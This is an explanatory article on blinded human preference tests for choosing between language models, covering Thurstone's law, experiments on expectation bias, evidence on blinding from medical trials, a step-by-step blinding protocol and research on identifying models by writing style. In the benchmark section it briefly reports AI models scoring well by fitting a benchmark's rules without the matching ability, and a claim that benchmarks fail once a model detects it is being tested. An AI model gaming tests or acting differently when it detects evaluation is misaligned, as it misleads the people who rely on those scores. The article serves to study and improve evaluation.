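# Blinded human preference as evidence about language-model quality

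## What is a blinded preference test?

A blinded preference test compares two language models. A person reads two answers to the same request, one from each model, without knowing which model wrote which, and records which answer is better. Many such choices together are evidence about which model does that kind of work better. Developers use these tests to rank models publicly and to decide whether a new version should replace an old one. By the 1920s, psychologists were already comparing samples of handwriting and school compositions in much the same way.

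A language model is a computer program that generates text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing until it can predict how a passage is likely to continue, then train it further to follow instructions. A user enters text, called the prompt, and the model returns text, called the output. Most models choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs.

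This variation is one reason why a single score can hide the differences between two models. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, collected 20 answers from each of four models and had people judge the best and worst answer from each. GPT-4 had the highest average, although its individual texts rated only moderately well. Luminous-Base, the lowest of the four on the public leaderboard used to pick the models, produced the top-rated text on most criteria in the pairwise comparisons. GPT-4 led because its worst answer was not much worse than its best. The researchers deliberately chose extreme answers, so the spread is probably smaller in ordinary use, but an average alone would not have shown it. Models also have different strengths. One may get more facts right while another writes plainer prose, and a single score for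 both depends on how much weight each is given.

### One comparison, from prompt to verdict

Suppose a small publisher uses a language model, the incumbent, to shorten texts and draft summaries. A newer model, the candidate, might replace it. One of the publisher's editors agrees to compare the two on 60 prompts from the team's recent work.

A colleague who will not do any judging runs the test. The first prompt might be a request to cut a 400-word book description down to 150 words. The colleague sends it to both models, pastes the two outputs side by side without names, and tosses a coin to decide which goes on the left. The colleague records the result in a key that the editor cannot see. The editor reads both outputs and writes down "left", "right" or "tie", then moves on to the next prompt. After the sixtieth verdict, the colleague opens the key and translates each "left" and "right"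 into a vote for one of the models. In this invented case, the editor prefers the candidate 30 times and the incumbent 18 times, and calls 12 ties.

Blinding means withholding the models' identities from the judge until the verdict is recorded. A blinded preference is a choice made under that condition, though the judge may still recognise a model by its style. A tie is a verdict that neither output is better. All other comparisons are decisive, and a model's win rate is the share of decisive comparisons it wins. On these 60 prompts, the candidate won 30 of the 48 decisive comparisons, an observed win rate of 62.5 percent. Its true win rate is the share it would win over an unlimited supply of similar prompts, and the preference margin is the distance between that rate and one half.

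Public platforms follow nearly the same sequence. On Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes, a visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and votes before seeing the models' names, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. In the editor's test, the colleague waits until the end to reveal the names, because an editor who learned them after every prompt would soon know both models' habits.

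The data company Scale AI runs a similar ranking inside a chat application, where users occasionally see a second model's answer next to the answer from the model they are using. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) lists four possible verdicts: left, right, "both good" and "both bad". Scale AI counts a tie as half a win for each model. Under that convention the candidate's result would be 36 out of 60, or 60 percent, so anyone who publishes a win rate should state how they treated ties.

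As the "both bad" button illustrates, a judge can prefer one output even when both are unacceptable, so teams combine preferences with gates. A gate is a measured quantity with a threshold that a candidate must meet before release. For example, the publisher might require that no more than 2 percent of a fixed set of test summaries contain factual errors. The gate is predeclared if the team wrote down and dated the 2 percent threshold before seeing any of the results it applies to.

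### Why compare outputs instead of scoring them?

An editor doesn't need a fixed standard to decide which of two texts is better. Giving each output a mark out of ten does require one, and marks drift. The same editor may give a paragraph a 7 in the morning and a 6 after lunch, and two editors may mean different things by a 7.

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone supplied a theory for this practice in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He started from the fact that someone who compares the same two specimens several times does not always choose the same one. He supposed that a specimen, such as a page of handwriting, makes an impression of quality on the observer, and that this impression varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value. He called the amount of variation "discriminal dispersion". The observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression on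 that occasion.

The inconsistency is then what makes measurement possible. If two specimens are almost equally good, the observer's choices split about evenly, and if they are far apart, the better one wins nearly every time. Thurstone's law converts the proportion of wins into a distance:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on a scale of quality, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions. The correlation r measures how closely the two impressions rise and fall together. The term x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations on the normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of times specimen 1 won. If each specimen wins half the time, x₁₂ is zero and the two have the same position on the scale. If specimen 1 wins 84 percent of the time, x₁₂ is about 1. In the simplest version of the law, with equal dispersions and no correlation, specimen 1 is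 then about 1.4 dispersions above specimen 2.

The correlation matters for the choice between comparing and scoring. Thurstone observed that a judge in a generous mood sees both specimens as a little better than usual. If the judge scores texts separately, at different times, the mood affects the scores directly. In a side-by-side comparison, it raises the judge's impression of both texts, so much of its effect cancels out. If two outputs are one unit apart and each has a dispersion of one unit, the better output wins about 76 percent of the time with no correlation and about 84 percent with a correlation of 0.5, so the same real difference is easier to detect.

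This advantage may be small in practice. Thurstone also described an opposite contrast effect, in which an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse and exaggerates the gap. For complex material such as handwriting, he thought it safe to assume the correlation was zero.

The editor's test also differs from Thurstone's basic case, in which one observer judges the same pair many times and may not answer "equal". The editor judges 60 different pairs once each and may call a tie. A divided result therefore reflects both the editor's inconsistency and real differences between prompts, since the candidate could be better at summaries and worse at letters.

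In a later essay in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone described his unit of measurement as "frankly subjective" but added that the method includes formal consistency checks. With three or more specimens, for example, the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C should match the distance from A to C. A test of only two models has no such check, because it yields a single proportion.

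Comparison is also slow. Popp and colleagues randomly assigned people to different methods of judging the same eight texts. Pairwise comparison took an average of 61 minutes and direct scoring took 26. The researchers estimated that telling the four models apart would take 299 participants with comparison, at a cost of about 3,670 euros, and 32 with scoring, at about 170 euros. Three of the five people they interviewed about the pairwise method found it tedious or exhausting, and some participants had begun to skim.

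Those figures are a serious objection to comparing many things at once. Eight texts make 28 pairs, and the participants judged every pair on every criterion. Two models make only one pair per prompt, so the editor reads 120 outputs under either method but gives half as many verdicts when comparing. In the experiment, GPT-4 came first under all four quantitative methods, though the order of the other models varied. Comparison also suits a choice between an incumbent and a candidate, because the judge answers the same question the team has to settle.

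### Why ask people when automatic tests exist?

Most published scores for language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that a computer can mark. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, and they usually work better than other tests for arithmetic or working code. But once two models both answer 97 or 98 questions out of 100 correctly, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and researchers call it saturated.

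A model can also score well on a benchmark without having the ability it is meant to measure. Benchmark questions circulate on the internet, and developers train their models on text from there. According to Sacra's investor research piece *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, answers to two well-known benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, leaked into training data, so models could in effect memorise them. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in October 2026, reports that AI developers had found their models scoring well by fitting a benchmark's rules without having the matching ability. It also quotes Arena's view that a fixed benchmark stops working once a model detects that it is being tested. Arena has an interest in that view because it sells an alternative to fixed benchmarks, but leaked answers are a problem whether or not Arena is right. The publisher's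 60 prompts mostly avoid this problem because they come from recent internal work that has never been online.

Many qualities have no answer key. For example, there is no single correct 150-word version of a book description. A program can count the words and check that the title is right, but whether the shorter text keeps the author's tone or would make anyone want to read the book is a matter of judgment. Researchers have written formulas that score a text by its resemblance to a reference answer, but Popp and colleagues cite earlier work in which these scores did not match human ratings well. The two agreed fairly well in their own experiment, where the task was to answer a factual question from a short passage and a good answer does resemble the source.

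Arena's ranking reflects which answers people prefer, not whether those answers are factually correct (The Next Web, 2026). A reader may well prefer a fluent answer that contains a mistake, and the publisher's gate on factual errors is meant to catch such answers.

### Whose preference?

The largest collection of blinded preferences comes from anonymous volunteers on Arena, a free website. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that by June 2026 visitors had cast more than 82 million votes and the site had over 10 million visitors a month. On November 22, 2026, the ranking for everyday chat alone covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place,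 7 points ahead of another Google model (Arena, 2026). Arena calculates these ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which is related to Thurstone's law. Users may also compare models whose names they can see, but only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

In September 2025 Arena began selling detailed analyses of its users' votes to companies, including AI developers whose models it ranks. By June 2026 this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of 100 million dollars a year. The revenue depends on how much customers use the service rather than on recurring subscriptions, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October 2026 investors valued Arena at 3.1 billion dollars, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), an article on the trade site HedgeCo.Net.

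Developers use the crowd's votes to advertise models that rank highly and to choose between versions of unreleased models, which appear on the site under codenames. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, appeared as "Nano-Banana" before its release. A crowd this large covers a wider range of requests and tastes than any single office could. But nobody knows how carefully a given voter read or whether that voter could have spotted an error. A ranking for everyday chat is also weak evidence of how well a model shortens book descriptions.

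Developers pay people with medical or legal training to judge answers in those fields. These specialists can notice a wrong dosage or a misread statute that most volunteers would miss. Developers use the specialists' judgments both to train models and to test them. Because specialists expect a fee, unlike Arena's volunteers, developers have reason to reserve them for questions that need their training.

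A team choosing a model for its own work can also ask one of its members to act as a trusted judge, meaning a person picked for known competence and honesty, as the publisher picked its editor. OpenAI has similarly asked experienced testers to try its models by hand before release. The editor knows the house style and the readers, can explain a verdict when a colleague questions it, and will have to work with whichever model wins. Sixty verdicts from such a person bear directly on whether the publisher should switch, unlike millions of votes on other people's prompts. But they also reflect one person's taste. If the editor particularly likes short sentences, that preference will tilt all 60 verdicts the same way, whereas in a large crowd the quirks of different voters partly offset one another.

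## How much does expectation sway a judge?

Suppose the publisher's colleague had left the models' names on the outputs. The editor would have known which output in each pair came from the team's current model and which came from the newer one, and might have expected the newer one to do better. Expectation bias is a shift in a verdict caused by what the judge believes about the source, not by the output. Researchers measure it by keeping a product the same and changing only the description people read.

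### Identical products, different labels

Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people four pairs of products to try: two computer mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in cosmetic features, such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers varied which version got which label, which one people tried first and where each appeared, so that cosmetic differences, order and position could not favour the "new" version overall. After trying each pair, participants said which version they preferred.

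Up to 77 percent of participants, or about 37 out of 48, chose the version labelled "new". That is the highest share among the four products, so the typical effect was probably smaller. The label also affected quality scores, with participants rating the "new" search engine up to 7.1 percent higher than an identical one. With the chatbots, scores followed preference instead of the label, and people rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6 percent higher than the other, although the two were the same. So if a team asks a judge for a preference and then a score out of ten, the two answers are not independent.

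Participants who were keener on new technology in general were not protected from the bias.

A poor reputation can lower a verdict in the same way. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, let people choose between two versions of a fictional model, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, produced the answers for both. One group of 173 people also saw energy grades, which were good for the three-star version and poor for the five-star version, and 68 of them chose the three-star version. Those 68 reported lower satisfaction than the people who chose five stars (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). But these participants picked their own label, and people who choose the greener option may rate things differently. Ma and colleagues assigned the labels, so their result is stronger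 evidence that the label was the cause.

### A simple model of a biased judge

A little arithmetic turns a figure like 77 percent into a measure of bias. Let d be the true difference in quality between the candidate and the incumbent, as the judge would see it on average with the names hidden. Let b be the push that the judge's expectations add, positive if they favour the candidate. Let e be noise, the variation from one comparison to the next, which averages zero. The judge picks the candidate when

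d + b + e > 0

If the noise follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, the candidate's win rate is

P = Φ((d + b) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. With b at zero, this is Thurstone's law again, and σ is the square-root term in it.

Ma and colleagues used identical products, so d was zero. A 77 percent preference then means that Φ(b/σ) is 0.77, which makes b about 0.74σ. This estimate is rough because, with only 48 people, the result is compatible with anything from about 0.3σ to 1.2σ. The noise also includes differences in taste between people, so one person judging many pairs could have a larger or smaller bias relative to their own noise.

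The table below gives the candidate's expected win rate at several true differences, first with no bias and then with a bias of 0.74σ in its favour.

| True difference (d, in units of σ) | Win rate with no bias | Win rate with a bias of 0.74σ |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 16% | 40% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 59% |
| 0 | 50% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 89% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% |

At a true difference of −0.5, the incumbent is the better model and would win 69 percent of blinded comparisons, but a judge who expects the candidate to be better would choose the candidate in 59 percent. Bias matters most when the models are close, which is also when a team most needs a careful test. It matters less when they are far apart. A candidate that is better by 2σ wins about 98 percent of comparisons with an unbiased judge, and still wins 90 percent if the judge has a bias of 0.74σ against it.

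More comparisons don't remove the bias. Noise averages out over many prompts, but the bias pushes every verdict in the same direction. If the two models are equal and the bias is 0.74σ, the candidate would usually win between 65 and 89 percent of 50 decisive comparisons, and between 76 and 78 percent of 5,000. Both tests wrongly favor the candidate, and the larger one makes its advantage look much more certain.

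The team also can't subtract the bias afterwards using the win rate alone, because the win rate depends only on the sum of d and b. The editor's observed win rate of 62.5 percent corresponds to a sum of about 0.32σ. If the names had been visible, the candidate might have been better and the editor neutral, or the models might have been equal and the editor biased by less than half the amount that a 77 percent preference implies. To estimate b on its own, a team would need extra comparisons in which it knows d is zero, as Ma and colleagues did. Even then, the bias might differ between kinds of prompt. *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, an article on medical research methods, similarly concludes that no analytical technique can reliably correct a trial result once knowledge of the treatment has biased it.

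Expectation can also sway judgments that would otherwise be ties. An editor who could see the names and favored the candidate in all 12 ties would have turned a 30–18 result into 42–18, or 70 percent, while favoring the incumbent in those ties could have made it 30–30.

### Does using a model correct the first impression?

People in these experiments had little time with each product. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested whether judges who work with a model for longer discover how good it is, whatever its reputation. They recruited 162 paid participants online in the United States.

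Each participant used one of six models. Three came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4), so each family had a weak, a middling and a strong model. A web page described a model from the same family, giving its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The model on the page was often not the one that would answer. The researchers paired each model with each of the three descriptions in its family and assigned nine people to each pairing, so 54 people read an accurate description, 54 read about a stronger model than theirs, and 54 read about a weaker one. Morabito and colleagues call the last two groups "oversold" and "undersold".

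Everyone then worked with their model on three tasks. They tried to reproduce a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of initials. Before and after the session, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5, and its intelligence from 1 to 7.

| Rating before use | Oversold | Accurate description | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
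| Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Intelligence (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

Oversold participants started with the highest opinions and undersold participants with the lowest. Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from the undersold group, because the oversold group's ratings barely differed from those of people who read an accurate description. A weak reputation therefore seems to have affected ratings more than a strong one.

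Morabito and colleagues place the first questionnaire before the web page when they describe the procedure, but elsewhere they treat the answers as an effect of reading the page. If participants did answer first, the page cannot have caused the gap in perceived intelligence. It is more likely that the procedure is loosely worded, since random assignment would rarely produce a gap this large by chance.

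After the tasks, oversold participants lowered their ratings and undersold participants raised them. The further the description had been from the truth, the larger the correction. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. The correction is well supported, but the remaining gap is less certain because they do not give each group's average rating after use or test whether the gap could be due to chance. The design lends the claim of a remaining gap some support, because two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in its family and two thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. If the oversold group still gave higher ratings at the end, they did so despite mostly having worse models.

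The quality of the finished work depended on the model participants actually used. GPT-5 scored each piece from 1 to 5 against a set of criteria, without information on which model the participant had used or read about. Using a model one level stronger raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. Describing the model one level more favorably, from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight drop to a gain of nearly 0.4, so the description may have had a modest effect or none. Stronger models improved the messages and the initials but not the pictures, probably because the same image generator drew every picture.

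Morabito and colleagues asked what made people change their minds about a model. Whether the model had met their expectations predicted the change, as did how much more confident they felt using it, but GPT-5's scores for their work did not. Those scores were a noisy measure of quality, however. Their average correlation with human ratings was only 0.30, about the same as that between two human raters. Such noise hides real relationships, so people may have responded to quality more than the analysis could detect.

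In this experiment GPT-5 served as an AI judge, a language model that judges outputs in place of a person. Names sway people, but Morabito and colleagues consider it unclear whether naming the model behind an output would change an AI judge's score. They say so despite citing a 2026 paper by Sun and colleagues, which reports that cues about expected quality bias both language models and people. Until there is better evidence, a team that uses an AI judge can leave the names out of the judge's instructions.

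### How a belief reaches the verdict

Expectation can alter a verdict in several ways, and a test that prevents one may not prevent the others. A judge may read ambiguous evidence favourably. A user may work differently with a model they believe in, and so get different results. A participant may report the answer the researcher seems to want.

Experiments with sham AI help to separate the first two. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble words and told some of them that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them. There was no AI, and everyone in the first experiment received the same 20 puzzles. Among the 255 people whose results were analysed, those who believed that the system was adapting to their mistakes expected to do better than those who expected no help. Afterwards they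 still thought they had done better, although the groups' error rates did not differ significantly. Every group's opinion of its own performance fell by a similar amount after the puzzles, so the difference between groups remained.

In the first experiment, however, people who believed that an AI was reading their stress through a webcam did not rate their performance significantly higher. In a second experiment, 100 people tried the puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam system. They rated their performance higher with it, but their error rates again showed no significant difference.

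Other experiments have found small changes in performance too. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had people identify letters that flashed briefly on a screen, once with a supposed AI switched on and once with it off. When people thought it was on, they responded in 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and answered correctly 90.1 percent of the time instead of 89.4. Ma and colleagues found that people clicked off target 9.7 percent less often with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2 percent fewer errors with the "new" keyboard. These people were using the equipment themselves, so extra care or effort could have improved their results.

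Kloft and colleagues had also told half of their participants that the AI had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. People in both groups still expected to do better with the AI on. On average, participants estimated their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. Many may not have taken in the negative description. In a follow-up survey, people who had to pass a quiz on it no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster. Telling a judge to ignore a model's reputation may therefore not work.

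Morabito and colleagues found that when making up phrases from initials, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, often just telling the model to try again. Undersold participants sent fewer and longer ones, and built more on the model's suggestions. Part of this difference may come from the models themselves, because oversold participants mostly used weak ones, and someone who gets a poor answer has more reason to ask for another. Klesel and Messer found no significant difference in the number or length of prompts, although by their own calculation their experiment had little chance of detecting one.

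The wish to please a researcher can lead people to prefer one product even when they see no difference between the products. Ma and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Dell and colleagues showed people two identical alternatives, and participants tended to favour the one they believed the researcher had made. Similarly, if the publisher's director has already praised the candidate in a meeting, an editor who can see the names may hesitate to vote against it 40 times.

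The editor's test rules out one of these routes because the colleague sends the prompts, so the editor cannot coax better work out of a favoured model. Hiding the names addresses the other two, because an editor who doesn't know which output came from the candidate cannot be swayed by a model's reputation or slant the judgement to please the director. If the editor instead tried each model under its own name for a week, all three routes would be open.

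### Do anonymous votes have the same problem?

Morabito and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from their experiment. They argue that the preference data behind public leaderboards such as Arena reflect how well developers manage expectations "at least as much as the model itself".

Their experiment doesn't support this. Each participant rated a single model after reading its name and a description of its abilities, whereas Arena's ranking counts only votes between two unnamed answers. In a paired comparison, b is the difference between what the judge expects of one output and of the other. A visitor's general enthusiasm for AI applies equally to both answers, so it cancels out. Expectation can favour one model only if the visitor has some idea which answer it wrote.

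Morabito and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They recommend that evaluations based on users' judgments either hide the models' identities or measure users' expectations, and Arena already hides identities. They also point out that anonymity works only if users can't recognise a model from its output. This is a real weakness of anonymous votes, but how much it matters depends on how often voters recognise models, which this experiment did not measure.

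The experiment applies more clearly to ratings people give when they can see the model's name, such as companies' user satisfaction surveys, ratings inside chat applications, and first impressions posted when a developer announces a new model. Leaderboards can contribute to the bias in these ratings. Morabito and colleagues' web page showed reasoning and creativity scores based on Arena's rankings, so a ranking built from anonymous votes helped set the expectations of people who then used a named model.

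### Evidence from medical trials

Medical researchers have studied this problem across hundreds of trials. In a randomised trial, an assessor records each patient's outcome, such as whether a wound has healed. An assessor who knows which treatment the patient received is much like an editor who can see the models' names.

Researchers often express the effect of this knowledge as a ratio of odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome with a treatment to the odds without it, so a lower number favours the treatment. Researchers divide the odds ratio from unblinded assessments by the one from blinded assessments. The result is 1 if blinding makes no difference, and less than 1 if unblinded assessors are more favourable to the treatment. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized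 trials*, reviewed 41 studies of how trial methods affect results. For unblinded assessors judging subjective outcomes, they estimated the ratio at 0.69 (95 percent confidence interval 0.51 to 0.93) and rated the certainty of this evidence as high. At that ratio, if blinded assessors found that a treatment reduced the odds of a bad outcome by 20 percent, unblinded assessors would report a reduction of about 45 percent.

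Expectation has less effect on outcomes that leave little room for interpretation, such as death. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) found a ratio of 1.01, or practically no effect, when objective and subjective outcomes were analyzed together. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes alone, the ratio was 0.64. A preference between two book descriptions is about as subjective as an outcome can be, so the figures for subjective outcomes are more relevant.

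A large study known as MetaBLIND came to a different result. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials and found no evidence of an average difference from blinding patients, healthcare providers or assessors. The ratio for trials not reported as double-blind compared with double-blind ones was 1.02, with a range of uncertainty from 0.90 to 1.13. They also distinguished between types of outcome, so mixing objective outcomes such as death with subjective ones doesn't explain the result. They thought that blinding might matter less than researchers often believe, or that their study's limitations might have hidden its effect. They called for the work to be repeated and recommended that trials keep using blinding in the meantime.

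The second explanation deserves to be taken seriously, because trials that blind their assessors differ from trials that don't in many other ways, and researchers may take more trouble over blinding when they expect bias to be a problem. Both facts can mask an effect when one set of trials is compared with another. A better comparison has blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three studies of this kind, covering 83 trials. In one study, doctors running cancer trials overestimated how many patients had responded, compared with independent reviewers who did not know the treatments. Across the three studies, the ratio was 0.86 (confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92). Pitre and colleagues also considered the MetaBLIND result too imprecise to settle the question, since it was compatible with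 bias in either direction.

The direct comparisons suggest that unblinded assessors probably do have a bias, but a fairly small one. By a standard conversion, ratios of 0.86 and 0.69 correspond to shifts of about 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. These measure the spread of patients' outcomes, not a judge's noise, so they don't transfer exactly to the model of the biased judge. As a rough guide, a bias of 0.1σ to 0.2σ would give one of two equal models between 54 and 58 percent of the wins, far less than the 77 percent that Ma and colleagues observed. The gap makes sense because their participants were choosing between identical products and had little to go on except the label and the colour, whereas a medical assessor has a patient to examine.

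Expectation appears to sway people who experience a treatment more than those who assess it from outside. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, patients who knew which treatment they were getting exaggerated its benefits by 0.56 standard deviations compared with patients who did not. An employee who spends a month with a new model is in a similar position to the patient, so expectation may sway them more than an editor who, like an outside assessor, only reads finished texts.

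The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. Pitre and colleagues expected unblinded trials to make treatments look better in general, but allowed that the bias could sometimes run the other way. The publisher's editor might be excited about a new model or attached to the familiar one, and might not know which. Even a bias of 0.2σ would account for more than half of the 0.32σ that corresponds to the editor's 62.5 percent, while hiding the names takes only some of a colleague's time.

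## How is the blind kept, and when does it fail?

A blind can fail before the editor reads anything, for example if the editor helped choose the prompts. It can also fail during reading, if the editor recognises one model's style. A colleague who follows a strict order of steps can prevent most procedural failures. Recognisable style is harder to deal with, so the team also has to measure how often the editor can tell which model wrote a text.

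### The protocol in order

The colleague starts by fixing the version of both models. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a three-week test may end with a different incumbent. *PieArena* (2026), a comparison of models in negotiations, distinguishes dated model names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, from undated ones, such as gemini-2.5-flash. A dated name refers to a fixed version, while the provider may update the model behind an undated name. Some models have no dated version. OpenAI had not provided one for the later form of GPT-4o when *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) appeared.

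Teams that reach a model through a reseller should also check that it is the model advertised. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that identifies a model from forty one-word answers to everyday questions. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, the method confirmed the advertised model at 92 of 96 services. One of the other four appeared to be serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, though the provider denied it. Another matched the advertised model with its reasoning switched off.

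Settings matter as much as model names, so the colleague records the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every request), the randomness setting, the length limit and the amount of reasoning each model may do. If a model has no fixed version, the colleague can generate all 120 outputs on one day and save them so that a later update can't affect the test. The publisher may still end up using an updated version that nobody compared.

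A colleague of the editor draws the prompts at random from the log of recent requests, because an editor who picks them may unintentionally favour tasks that suit one model. The colleague should also leave out any job the editor handled. The publisher already uses the incumbent model, so the editor may have read its answer to that request and would recognise it.

The colleague then generates the outputs without the editor's involvement. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant put 62 questions to ten models, saved the 620 answers and later rated them with the identifying details removed. Any participant who remembered an answer from the collection stage knew which model had written it.

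Each model gets one attempt per prompt, and the first output counts. Without that rule, the colleague could keep trying until a favourite model produced something good. The team also needs a rule for failures. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a protocol for AI judges, drops a prompt if any model fails to answer it, and acknowledges that this may bias the selection. The publisher would do better to show the editor a refusal like any other output. If those prompts were dropped, a candidate that refused one request in ten would not be marked down for it.

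The colleague pastes both outputs into the same plain template, which removes file names, timestamps and differences in font, and searches the texts for any mention of a model or developer. For each prompt, the colleague tosses a coin to decide which output goes on the left, because if the candidate were always on the left, a single giveaway would identify it in all 60 pairs.

Besides hiding the key, the colleague avoids discussing the outputs with the editor until the test is over. Medical researchers have more experience with keeping assessors blind than AI developers do. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reviews 52 recent trials in leading psychiatry journals. Of the 44 that reported blinded assessors, only 27 explained how they kept them blind, and most of those described a single method. Some teams put assessors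 and therapists in different buildings, or asked assessors to leave meetings before anyone talked about treatment. Eleven trials had a way to replace an assessor who found out which treatment a participant had received.

The person who counts the votes can work blind too. The protocol for a trial of spinal injections, *Study Protocol- Lumbar Epidural Steroid Injections for Spinal Stenosis (LESS)*, keeps the treatment codes masked until the researchers have finished every planned analysis. The publisher could likewise call the models P and Q until someone has decided how to handle awkward cases, such as a verdict the editor forgot to write down.

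Finally, the editor records each verdict with a short reason before anyone opens the key. An editor who already knew which model wrote which text could easily find a reason to fit. The recorded reasons also help later to separate preferences based on the text, such as "tighter ending", from those based on a guess about which model wrote it, such as "this is obviously the new one".

### Identical pairs and swapped repeats

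The colleague can mix in some control comparisons, left out of the final count, to check whether the editor tends to choose the left-hand text or to find differences where there are none. The 60 comparisons alone don't show this.

In an identical pair, the same model has answered the same prompt twice. The editor doesn't know which pairs these are. One output may be better by luck, but over many pairs neither side has an advantage. If the editor chooses the left output in at least nine of ten decisive identical pairs, the editor probably favors the left, since an editor with no side preference would do that about 1 percent of the time.

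Identical pairs also give a baseline for ties. The editor called ties in 12 of the 60 real comparisons, or 20 percent. If the editor also calls ties in only 20 percent of the identical pairs, the low tie rate in the real comparisons is not evidence that the models differ. The editor is choosing between individual texts, and two texts from one model can differ as much as two texts from different models.

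In a swapped repeat, the editor sees a real pair again with the sides reversed, preferably some days later. An editor with a steady preference chooses the same text, which is now on the opposite side. An editor who chooses the same side twice has chosen a different text each time, which can happen because position affects the choice or because the texts are nearly equal. Several repeats help to distinguish these causes, since an undecided editor will choose left twice about as often as right twice, while an editor with a habit of favoring one side will mostly repeat that side.

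Showing a judge two identical responses can reveal a habit of favoring one side when there is little else to go on. Repeating a pair with the sides swapped tests whether that habit is strong enough to override a difference the judge saw the first time.

The coin toss puts each model on the left about half the time, so an editor's habit of choosing one side doesn't favour either model, but it does make the measured difference between them smaller. If the editor chose the left output regardless of content in one comparison out of five, a true win rate of 62.5 percent would appear as 60 percent.

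### How outputs reveal their source

Language models have writing habits that software can learn to recognize. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on about 10,000 outputs from each of five chat models. The classifier correctly identified the source of new outputs 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

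They went on to remove one kind of clue at a time:

| What the classifier saw | Correct among five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original outputs | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

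Models are identifiable mostly by their word choice. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", for instance, while Claude tended to use "based on" and "according to". But paraphrased responses were still easy to identify, so models must also differ in what they mention.

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* that these habits appear even when nobody intends them. Their classifier identified which of six model families had produced a text 85 percent of the time, against 17 percent by chance. They then trained three models with the same data and design, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training texts. The classifier still identified the source 46 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. These models had not had the later training that turns them into assistants, so the exact figures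 may not carry over to chat models.

In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) tested a detector on pairs of answers to prompts from Arena. Each pair had one answer from a target model and one from another model. The detector picked out the target model's answer 91 percent of the time for GPT-4o, 95 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 100 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena's anonymity therefore doesn't hold against a trained program. These results don't show whether ordinary visitors recognise models anywhere near as often.

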